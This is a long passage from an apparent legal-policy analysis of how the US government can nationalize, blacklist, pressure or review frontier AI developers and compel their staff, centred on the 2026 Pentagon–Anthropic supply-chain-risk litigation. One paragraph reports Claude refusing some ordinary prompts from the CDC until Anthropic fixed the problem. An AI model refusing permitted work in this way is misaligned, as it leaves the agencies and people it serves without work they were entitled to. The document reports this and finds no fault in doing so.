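A copy of the weights might be the cheapest thing for the government to take, but it is also the thing for which the government would have the most trouble finding a statute. Courts base compensation on what the owner has lost, and a company that can keep selling its model has lost mainly the license fee it could have charged the government. Compensation would be far higher if the agency leaked the weights or gave them to a competitor.

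### Nationalization by a new act of Congress

Congress could solve the problem of authority by passing a law to take a developer's shares or assets. It did something similar in the 1970s, when it transferred the lines of the Northeast's bankrupt railroads to Conrail, a new company that the government financed and came to own. The Supreme Court allowed the plan in 1974 because the owners could sue for any shortfall in what they received. The lines changed hands in April 1976, but the government did not agree on a price with Penn Central, the largest of the railroads, until late 1980, when they settled on about $2.1 billion. A takeover of Anthropic would involve hundreds of times as much money and a much less predictable business.

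Two recent proposals in Congress mention nationalization, but neither would let anyone take over a company. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing program for advanced AI at the Energy Department. One of the program's duties would be to develop options for government oversight, including "potential nationalization", in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. A draft proposal by Senator Marsha Blackburn has similar wording.

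If passed, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would still require developers to supply their code, training data and model weights on request, and would bar them from deploying an advanced system without taking part in the program. The government would then cite *Monsanto* to argue that developers had accepted these terms in return for permission to deploy their models. Developers would answer that a duty to submit weights for testing does not let an agency use them for anything else.

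Senator Bernie Sanders has argued that the government should own half of each large AI company, according to the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Buying half of Anthropic at the offering price would cost the government $750 billion. A company that agrees to give up shares in a negotiation, however, has no claim for a taking.

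The journalist Spencer Ackerman makes the plainest left-wing case for taking over the companies in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). He calls advanced AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy executives. Some researchers at the leading companies say publicly that the technology might kill everyone, and the public can't see inside the companies to judge whether they are right. Ackerman therefore considers control of AI a question of sovereignty that voters, not shareholders, should decide.

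That argument has some force whatever one thinks of the executives, because the companies describe their products as a matter of national security. Public ownership could also reduce the pressure to release a model before a competitor does, at least if the government took over all the leading American companies, since any left in private hands would keep racing.

Ackerman's legal plan is much weaker. He suggests using the Defense Production Act and wants the owners to get nothing. But that act lost its power to requisition property in 1953, and the Fifth Amendment requires payment whichever statute the government uses. Congress can sometimes ban a dangerous activity without paying the businesses it closes, so it might not have to pay a company it stops from training large models, but it would have to pay to keep the models for its own use. Since Anthropic is now a public company, confiscation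 would also hurt ordinary people who hold its shares through funds and pensions.

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market think tank R Street, argues the opposite. He says companies discover which ideas work by competing, and that officials who owned AI companies would have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. He objects to partial public stakes for the same reason and prefers broad-based taxes or general regulation. He also worries about freedom of speech, which is a serious concern because so many people use AI to write and find information. A private developer can refuse to help with domestic surveillance, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon, whereas preventing such uses at a government-owned developer would depend on the law and the developer's own officials.

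Thierer's argument about competition is less convincing for a model that its developer considers too dangerous to sell. The market can't easily test such a model, and someone still has to decide who can use it. But the government could make that decision by regulation, without buying the company.

jhallard's essay objects to a forced takeover on practical grounds that don't depend on views about markets. The most important researchers are often already rich, and many chose their employer for its mission, so some would leave after a takeover and others would work less hard. Customers would leave as the models fell behind, and the company would lose the revenue and usage data it needs to train new ones. The government would end up controlling a company that no longer leads the field. This scenario is hypothetical and assumes that each loss makes the next more likely. It may become less realistic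 as AI systems do more of the research, because a government that held the model weights would then also control part of the research workforce.

The Cairo Review essay finds a similar problem in China. Beijing can make companies cooperate far more easily than Washington can, but it has mostly steered its AI companies rather than taken them over, because it needs their engineers, customers and freedom to experiment. The essay expects American developers to become something like defense contractors, with private owners, classified work and a duty to put the government first in a crisis. It names four events that could push Washington further: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on a company's models, or a Chinese breakthrough. The undetected training run and the Chinese breakthrough could happen without warning,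 and Congress would then be setting a price for the companies during an emergency.

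## Blacklisting, contracts, equity stakes and voluntary review

The government can pressure an AI developer without taking its property, because it is a very large customer and no company has a right to a federal contract. An agency can end most contracts for its own convenience and usually owes only the cost of the work already done and of winding up. In 2026 the Pentagon went further against Anthropic, using two statutes that also let it shut a supplier out of other companies' defense work.

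### The two supply-chain statutes

A supply-chain-risk designation is a finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier, and sometimes its products, from government contracts. Two statutes authorize these designations. The older is section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), traced it to 2010, when Congress feared that suppliers' parts could bring counterfeit or malicious code into military systems. The newer is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, interpreted in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

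| | Section 3252 | The 2018 act (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The secretary of defense | The head of an agency |
| The risk | That "an adversary" may sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions to, or otherwise subvert a system | That "any person" may sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions to, extract data from, or otherwise manipulate a product |
| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Information technology more broadly |
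| Notice to the company | The statute requires none in advance | Notice and a chance to respond in advance, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action |
| Where the company can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Under either statute, the official must make a written finding that national security requires the exclusion as a way to lower supply-chain risk, and that no milder step is reasonably available. Under section 3252, the secretary must also tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures the Pentagon considered and why they would not work.

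An exclusion can cover direct contracts and subcontracts. Neither statute lets an agency take a model's weights or make the supplier work for it. Neither statute lets the Pentagon bar a defense contractor from doing unrelated business with the supplier.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, the terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding.

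In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough.

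The disagreement became public in January 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department also calls itself the Department of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. On February 24 he met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept that language. Hegseth said that if the company refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

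Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, later noted that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Both threats, however, had the same aim as bargaining tools. The Pentagon does not seem to have invoked the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether a priority order can make a developer give up its terms of use.

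Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media and added that no military contractor, supplier or partner could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

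Hegseth signed the formal determinations under both statutes on March 3. The determinations relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei a new contract draft and wrote that they were "very close here". Days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

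### The ruling in California

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. In San Francisco, Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 that blocked the president's directive, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under section 3252. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

She read the statute as covering covert acts such as hacking and sabotage, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. Under her reading, being stubborn in a negotiation doesn't make a supplier a potential adversary. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps. Its records contained no discussion of less intrusive measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, although the department's regulations assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence.

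Lin held that the government had also violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael's memo had said that the company's risk level rose as it began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found a due process violation too, because agencies acted before giving Anthropic notice or a chance to respond. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on commercial activity.

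Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers, as well as some claims against agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier. Her ruling protects Anthropic from a government-wide ban and the section 3252 label, but it does not entitle the company to any contract.

### The ruling in Washington

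The D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military purchasing during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon.

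Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 act does not require a bad motive. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique by the technology industry association CCIA, reports that the majority read "manipulate" as skillfully arranging, operating or controlling, and "deny" as declining to grant. On that reading, a developer that trains its model to refuse certain tasks manipulates the product to deny a function, even if its reasons are good.

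The majority also rejected Anthropic's procedural and constitutional claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless because the Pentagon sent its supporting materials on March 19, let the company respond and refused on June 3 to change its decision. In the passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), they agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy but found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term. They noted that officials had kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons.

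Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on statutory grounds alone. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words, such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings differ more on the facts than on the statutes. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, since that statute requires an adversary and the 2018 act does not. But Lin found that public criticism had driven the government's actions, while Katsas found that the contract dispute had.

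### How good the Pentagon's case is

The Pentagon has a reasonable argument for refusing to depend on a supplier that limits lawful military uses, because commanders can't plan operations around having to ask the supplier for permission. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Officials were also alarmed when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael wrote that the question raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software.

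Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but that a supplier of something essential creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, and filed a brief supporting the Pentagon's side. The objection would still apply to a supplier with quite different politics, such as one that refused to let its model help with deportations or with arming a particular ally.

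The evidence that Anthropic could or would interfere with a model in use is much weaker. Claude does not change once it is installed on a military network, and the company can't alter it, shut it down or see what users ask. The Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before using it. Anthropic's two limits were contract terms, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them on those networks. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the use of Claude in the operation abroad.

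Katsas answered that the military will always need newer models and that Anthropic shapes how each of them behaves. The department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber," he wrote. He also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

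Katsas's point about future versions is sound, but it applies to every developer, because all of them shape their models in training. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If that is enough to justify a designation, an agency head could designate any AI company they had a reason to distrust.

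The Pentagon's other practical argument was that if it only stopped buying Claude directly, Claude would remain in products it bought from other companies. Lin replied that ordinary purchasing rules also restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred, and that Michael had not raised the problem in his memo. Katsas thought Hegseth could reasonably prefer a "clean break" to a slow review of every contractor's use of Claude.

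The wording of the 2018 act gives both sides some support. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs and wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary", which helps the Pentagon. But a law aimed at sabotage and spying is an odd place to put a power over contract terms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. Henderson's reading seems better, though not by much.

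### Where the cases stand

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse predicted on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not seem to have decided on the request by early December.

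The government had appealed Lin's preliminary injunction, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Her August decision was still in effect in late September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). As things stand, the 2018 act lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but the Pentagon can't rely on section 3252 or Hegseth's wider ban.

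### What the label does to contractors

The Justice Department described the section 3252 label narrowly in court. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the department gave assurances that a defense contractor could still use Claude for commercial work or for other federal agencies. The contractor could even use Claude under a general license to write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon separately told the contractor not to.

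Those assurances concerned section 3252, which no longer supports a label, and contractors can't be sure that the Pentagon will read the 2018 act in the same way. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. That advice is sensible for a company that earns most of its money from the Pentagon, because it can replace Claude much more easily than its main customer. It also may not be able to prove which parts of its software Claude helped to write.

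In the first weeks, more than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the label meant for them. The company told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". But Lin's injunction lifted the widest measures within a month, and Anthropic still held its record share sale in November. A smaller developer with mostly government customers might not have survived long enough to win in court.

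### Executive Order 14409

The government has also sought a say over models before their release. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a process for developers to give the government access to their most capable new models for up to 30 days before release. The process is voluntary under the order's text, which disclaims creating any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An executive order could hardly have made the process mandatory, since no statute requires a developer to ask permission before releasing a model to Americans.

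Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline. On June 26 OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked it to do this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. On July 8 the administration cleared a broad launch.

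Officials reportedly finished the detailed framework for these reviews in early August, but it was still secret in October, as *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to the framework, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Whether voluntary review is licensing in practice

Conner had already argued that it was, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. In his account, the administration sets the standards a model must meet, decides who gets it early and approves its public release date. He says the export order against Anthropic showed other developers what might happen if they refused. He worries most about favoritism. Without outsiders knowing, a president could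 hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, or let one political party use a new model before an election.

The GPT-5.6 release supports much of this. OpenAI plainly wanted to launch earlier, but it changed its plans because officials asked and waited for their approval. Kessler, who runs Commerce's export controls, has also reminded companies of the department's "tools", which makes it hard to treat a government request as purely voluntary.

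"Licensing" may be too strong a word, however. The delay lasted less than two weeks, and OpenAI would have broken no law by refusing. The company may also have had its own reasons to cooperate, since a model that helped criminals break into hospitals would have badly damaged it. Nobody knows what the government would do to a developer that declined a review and released a model without obvious security problems. Commerce could send another export letter, but its legal basis for controlling remote access to a model is weak.

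For a developer, the present voluntary arrangement is in some ways worse than a license. A licensing law would normally provide published criteria, a deadline, written reasons for a refusal and a right to appeal. The present arrangement has none of these, at least publicly. The developer also has no obvious grounds for a court challenge, because the government only asked and the company agreed. However, officials can move quickly and adjust to each model, which matters when developers release new ones every few months and Congress has passed no law on the subject.

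Conner accepts that the executive branch may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, and that the June action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Such a law would give the government more formal authority than it has now and make that authority easier to contest.

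### Federal equity stakes

The government can influence a company by owning shares in it, and the Trump administration has become a shareholder far more readily than its predecessors. By early 2026 it had taken, or agreed to take, stakes in at least ten companies, mostly in minerals and semiconductors. The amount of control these stakes give the government varies greatly.

In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10% of Intel, the chipmaker, for $8.9 billion. Most of the money came from grants already awarded to Intel under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to subsidize chip factories. Two weeks earlier, Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. The stake is nonetheless passive on paper, because the government got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The government also got the right to buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority ownership of its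 chip-manufacturing business, which discourages Intel from selling the business.

The government owns no ordinary shares in U.S. Steel but has much more control over it. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025, Trump demanded a "golden share" as a condition of approving the deal. The share lets the president veto certain decisions, including moving the headquarters, shifting jobs abroad and closing some plants. That September, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a mill in Illinois after the commerce secretary reportedly objected.

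A third example is MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of the company's stock, enough to become its largest shareholder, and guaranteed a minimum price for some of its output for ten years. The company would probably be reluctant to refuse a request from the Pentagon after that deal.

The federal government does not seem to own a stake in any frontier AI developer. The best-known proposal, Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for public ownership of half of each large AI company, would need an act of Congress. The Intel deal, in which the government converted grants into shares, would be hard to repeat with an AI developer. A tenth of Anthropic would cost $150 billion at its offering price, and the company has no comparable grants to convert.

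A golden share would cost almost nothing and could be much more useful to the government. It might give the president a veto over moving weights abroad, selling the company or cutting off a military customer. But the president could demand one from U.S. Steel only because a foreign company was buying it, and federal law lets the president block such purchases on national security grounds. An American developer with scattered shareholders has no such purchase for the president to block. Its directors could still agree to a golden share in return for, say, large contracts or protection from a competitor, though their shareholders might sue them for giving too much away.

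### Why companies give in

Direct federal contracts are probably the government's weakest source of pressure on the largest developers. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million over two years, which is little for a company valued in the hundreds of billions. The government has more leverage through other companies. Amazon and Google supply the military and also provide Anthropic with computing capacity. If they had obeyed Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, it could have lost the computers it needs to train and run its models.

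That ban had no legal basis, but Lin noted that the Pentagon could enforce it by quietly denying new contracts to companies that ignored it. A contractor would struggle to prove why it had lost a bid. None of the large cloud companies seems to have dropped Anthropic, which suggests that they doubted the order would last or thought the Pentagon needed them too much to punish them.

The government can also pressure AI developers through their chip supply. Most of the best chips come from Taiwan, and trade law still allows a president to put tariffs on imported semiconductors for national security reasons and to exempt favored buyers. The administration has also bargained over export licenses. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licenses, although the export control law bars fees for license applications. Neither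 company sued, since the licenses were worth far more to them than the payment.

Federal permits give the government less leverage, because states and local governments approve most data centers. A developer is more exposed to federal pressure if it builds on federal land, uses a nuclear reactor or needs a federal ruling on its connection to the grid. Officials can delay these approvals for many reasons, so a company may never know whether its politics was one of them.

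The threat of a formal order is most effective when the order would harm the developer before a court could rule. The government withdrew the June export letter before any judge ruled on it. The D.C. Circuit took more than six months to decide Anthropic's case, even on an expedited schedule. A developer facing a wait that long has a strong reason to settle.

Competition among AI developers adds to the government's leverage, because it can reward whichever company agrees first, whereas it would have to bargain with a sole supplier. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

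Anthropic's refusal also shows that a developer with the best model for an urgent task can refuse much of what the government asks, at least until a rival catches up. The government still wanted Anthropic's products. In April, while the Pentagon was defending the label in court, White House officials were discussing how to work with the company on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency had begun using the model.

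Informal pressure works best for things a company can easily give up, such as early access, test results or a short delay. The NSA went further when it asked developers to pause their code-breaking research, and at least two of them reportedly agreed without a public order. Informal pressure works much less well when the government needs months of skilled and willing work, because the engineers who would do that work have not signed the company's agreement and can leave.

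## What the law can require of staff

The government can seize a data center or block an export without the consent of the developer's staff, but forcing those people to work is much harder. The Constitution bans involuntary servitude, and the military can't draft anyone until Congress changes the law. The government has more power to keep researchers silent or bar them from sensitive projects, especially if they have signed a secrecy agreement or need a visa.

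### The ban on forced labor

The Thirteenth Amendment, ratified in 1865, abolished slavery and involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. Involuntary servitude generally means making people work through physical force, legal action or threats of either, according to *Thirteenth Amendment* (2022) in the Constitution Annotated, an official commentary. The ban applies to private employers as well as the government.

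The Supreme Court has used the Thirteenth Amendment to protect people who quit. An Alabama law presumed that a worker who took an advance on wages and then left had committed fraud, which was punishable by a fine or hard labor. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Court struck the law down because it used the threat of conviction to keep people at work. If an AI researcher takes a large signing bonus and leaves early, the company can sue for the money, but Congress could not make leaving a crime.

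The Court has also recognized exceptions, which OnLabor's *When is forced labor consistent with the general basic system* describes as judge-made. They include military service, jury duty, and sailors' contracts to finish a voyage. In *Butler v. Perry* (1916), the Court upheld a Florida law that made men work on the roads for six days a year unless they sent a substitute or paid $3. It reasoned that the Thirteenth Amendment was not meant to end duties that people had long owed to the state.

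Government lawyers could argue that working on a vital AI model during a crisis is a similar duty. The comparison is weak, because the government has no history of requiring months of skilled work for one company. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, argues that the Supreme Court's ruling upholding the military draft does not justify any civilian forced labor. The post was written to oppose compulsory national service, but its argument has some historical support. Even during World War II, Congress did not pass the law President Franklin Roosevelt requested in 1944 and again in 1945 to direct civilians into war work.

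### Conscription as it stands

The Supreme Court upheld the military draft in 1918, during a war that Congress had declared. It has never directly decided whether a draft requires a declared war, though lower courts rejected challenges to the drafts for Korea and Vietnam.

A president can't restart the draft alone. The Military Selective Service Act still requires men to register, but it has barred nearly all inductions since July 1, 1973, and Congress would have to lift that bar. According to the Selective Service System's *Report on Exemptions and Deferments for a Possible Military Draft* (2022), registration covers male citizens and male immigrants from 18 through 25. Men with green cards must register, but men on temporary work visas are exempt, as are all women.

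In December 2025 Congress told the Selective Service System to register men automatically, using federal records. The agency planned to do so by December 2026, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026–2030 Strategic Plan* (2026). It sent a proposed rule for White House review in March 2026, according to Military Times' *Automatic registration for US military draft eligible men to begin in December* (2026). Automatic registration should make the list more complete, but registration has traditionally recorded a man's name, birth date, Social Security number and address, not his profession.

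An ordinary draft would be a poor way to find AI engineers, because many of the most valuable ones are women, foreigners or men over 25. It would also be slow, since the Selective Service System aims to deliver draftees within 193 days of a Pentagon request.

The present draft law might even keep young engineers in their jobs, because it lets the president defer men whose work in industry or research the country needs. But the government can also threaten to end deferments to control where people work. In September 1918, machinists at munitions plants in Bridgeport, Connecticut, struck over pay. They went back after President Woodrow Wilson warned that if they stayed out, they would lose their draft exemptions as war workers and be barred from other war work for a year. If Congress restored the draft, a president could put similar pressure on a young engineer who wanted to leave an AI developer.

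### Drafting people by skill

Congress has drafted people for their skills before. A 1950 law, which expired in 1957, allowed a special draft of doctors, dentists and related specialists up to age 50 for as long as 21 months. The military also let young doctors defer service until they finished their training if they agreed to serve afterward. By one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *The Selective Service System and Draft Registration*, about two-thirds of the physicians who served between 1950 and 1973 came through the deferment program or the draft.

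Congress's auditors found in 1981 that no law then allowed a draft by specialty. In 1987 Congress had the Selective Service System design a standby plan for health workers. The plan would register men and women aged 20 to 45, and putting it into effect would require a new act of Congress and the president's approval.

Rosenberg (2004) reported in *‘Special skills draft’ on drawing board* that the Selective Service System had begun planning a draft of computer and language specialists in case Congress wanted one. But a national commission on military service concluded in 2020 that the plan for drafting health workers would be hard to copy in fields such as cybersecurity, which have no clear system of licenses. A state licensing board can list every surgeon, but nobody keeps a similar list of people who can fix a failing training run, and job titles at AI companies are little help in identifying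 them.

To draft AI engineers, Congress would have to pass a law that restored induction, allowed selection by occupation, defined the occupation and raised the age limit. It would also have to decide whether to include women. It came close to drafting women in 1945, when the House passed a bill to conscript nurses, but the Senate never acted on it. Many foreign engineers on temporary visas could avoid the draft by going home.

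The law would also have to specify where draftees worked. Work in uniform at a military laboratory would fit the exception for military service fairly well. But if the Army drafted an engineer and sent them back to the same job at Anthropic, working on products the company also sold, the engineer would have a strong argument that this was forced labor for a private employer.

In 1946, President Harry Truman asked Congress for power to draft striking railroad workers into the Army. They had gone on strike even though the government had seized the railroads. The strike ended while Truman was addressing Congress. The House passed his bill the same day, 306 to 13, but the Senate removed the draft provision a few days later, 70 to 13.

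### Strikes and resignations at a seized company

Truman also seized most of the country's soft-coal mines in May 1946. The government then signed an agreement on pay and conditions with John L. Lewis, the president of the United Mine Workers. That autumn Lewis declared the agreement over. A federal judge ordered the union not to strike, but the miners walked out. According to *United Mine Workers v. United States*, an encyclopedia entry on the case, the judge fined Lewis $10,000 and the union $3.5 million for contempt.

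The Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 sharply limits federal court orders against strikes. In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the Supreme Court held that the act did not apply because the government was in effect the miners' employer. The Court upheld the fine against union president John L. Lewis but found the union's fine excessive, as StrongSuit's *United States v. United Mine Workers of America* notes, and cut it to $700,000 on the condition that the union obey the lower court's orders.

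The ruling would help the government if an AI developer's staff organized a walkout after a lawful seizure, but much less if they left one at a time. The government had sued the union and its officers, not individual miners. The wartime seizure law then in force made it a crime to encourage a strike at a seized plant, but exempted people who merely stopped working. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 lets courts suspend some strikes for 80 days in a national emergency, but it also bars courts from making an individual employee work without consent.

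A researcher at a seized developer could almost certainly resign. A coordinated resignation would be riskier, because a judge might treat it as a strike if the staff were trying to win better terms and planned to return. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he was back within days. If the government had been running the company, its lawyers could have cited the miners' case to seek an order against the organizers. They would have had more trouble getting an order against an employee who had already started work at Microsoft.

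If the government bought a developer outright and made its staff federal employees, the staff would lose the right to strike, but they could still quit. President Ronald Reagan fired more than 11,000 air traffic controllers for striking in 1981. Dismissal is a serious threat to a controller, who has few other possible employers, but not to an AI researcher with several job offers.

Foreign researchers have less freedom. Someone on an H-1B visa, the main visa for skilled workers, generally has at most 60 days after leaving a job to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country. The government can also speed up or delay visa decisions. jhallard suggests officials could use this to steer researchers toward cooperative developers, but warns that threatening their right to work might do the industry more damage than seizing its computers.

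### Clearances and secrecy agreements

The government decides who can see its classified information, and a researcher who is denied access has little chance of getting a court to overturn the decision. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a laborer at a submarine base lost his job after the Navy denied him a security clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking. The Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that the board reviewing his dismissal could not examine the merits of the denial. Courts can still check whether an agency followed its own procedures, and they may hear some constitutional claims.

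Employees of private contractors have somewhat more protection. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), an aeronautical engineer had lost his clearance, and then his career, because of accusations from people he could not question. The Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the president had authorized this procedure. President Dwight Eisenhower responded with an order that gives contractors' employees a hearing in most cases. They can contest the evidence, though they may not see all of it, and the government still makes the final decision.

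An agency can't use a clearance requirement to remove people from ordinary commercial work. But if a developer's best model became part of a classified project, anyone without a clearance would have to stay away from that version. Noncitizens generally can't get a full clearance, so the effect could be severe. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, although some were already citizens or have since become citizens. jhallard points out that officials could grant exemptions from the clearance requirement to the developers they preferred.

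People who receive a clearance sign an agreement never to disclose classified information without permission. Those who see the most sensitive intelligence also agree to submit their writing for review, even after they leave. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, broke a similar promise in 1977 by publishing a book about the fall of Saigon without the agency's approval. The government did not claim that the book contained any secrets, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made him give up everything he earned from it because he had broken the trust he accepted when he signed his agreement.

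An AI researcher who has signed no agreement with the government has no duty to show it drafts before publishing. The National Security Agency is reportedly interested in clearances for cryptography researchers at AI companies. A researcher who accepted one might have to show the agency drafts for life, and declining could mean leaving the project.

Most AI researchers have signed a confidentiality agreement with their employer. The government can't normally enforce that agreement, but if it owned the company, it could sue a former employee for taking files or revealing trade secrets. In California, however, employers generally can't forbid people to join a competitor, so the employee could still take their experience to one.

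### Duties that need no signature

Some restrictions apply to everyone. The Espionage Act punishes people who disclose national defense information, but courts have generally read it to cover information the government itself keeps secret. The Act would therefore protect a Pentagon file inside a model better than a training method the developer invented. The rules on Restricted Data also cover private work, but only on nuclear subjects. A researcher who explains controlled technology to a foreign colleague may also need an export license, even if both work in the same office.

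No general law stops an American AI researcher from traveling to Beijing or taking a job there. The State Department can revoke a passport if the holder's activities abroad are likely to cause serious damage to national security or foreign policy. The Supreme Court upheld that power in *Haig v. Agee* (1981), a case involving a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's staff and sources overseas. Revoking a researcher's passport merely for accepting a foreign job would go well beyond that case.

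The Commerce Department has a more practical tool. Its October 2022 rule against helping China make advanced chips applied to American citizens and green-card holders wherever they worked, and some left jobs at Chinese companies soon afterward. A similar rule would have a good legal basis if it covered Chinese military AI, but a weaker one if it covered all Chinese AI companies, because the underlying power mainly concerns weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence.

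Federal law bars former intelligence officers who held certain sensitive positions from working for foreign governments, in some cases permanently. Congress could set similar limits for AI staff who had handled the most capable models. People who knew about the limits when they accepted the job would find them harder to challenge than people who learned of them after joining.

### Screening staff at AI companies

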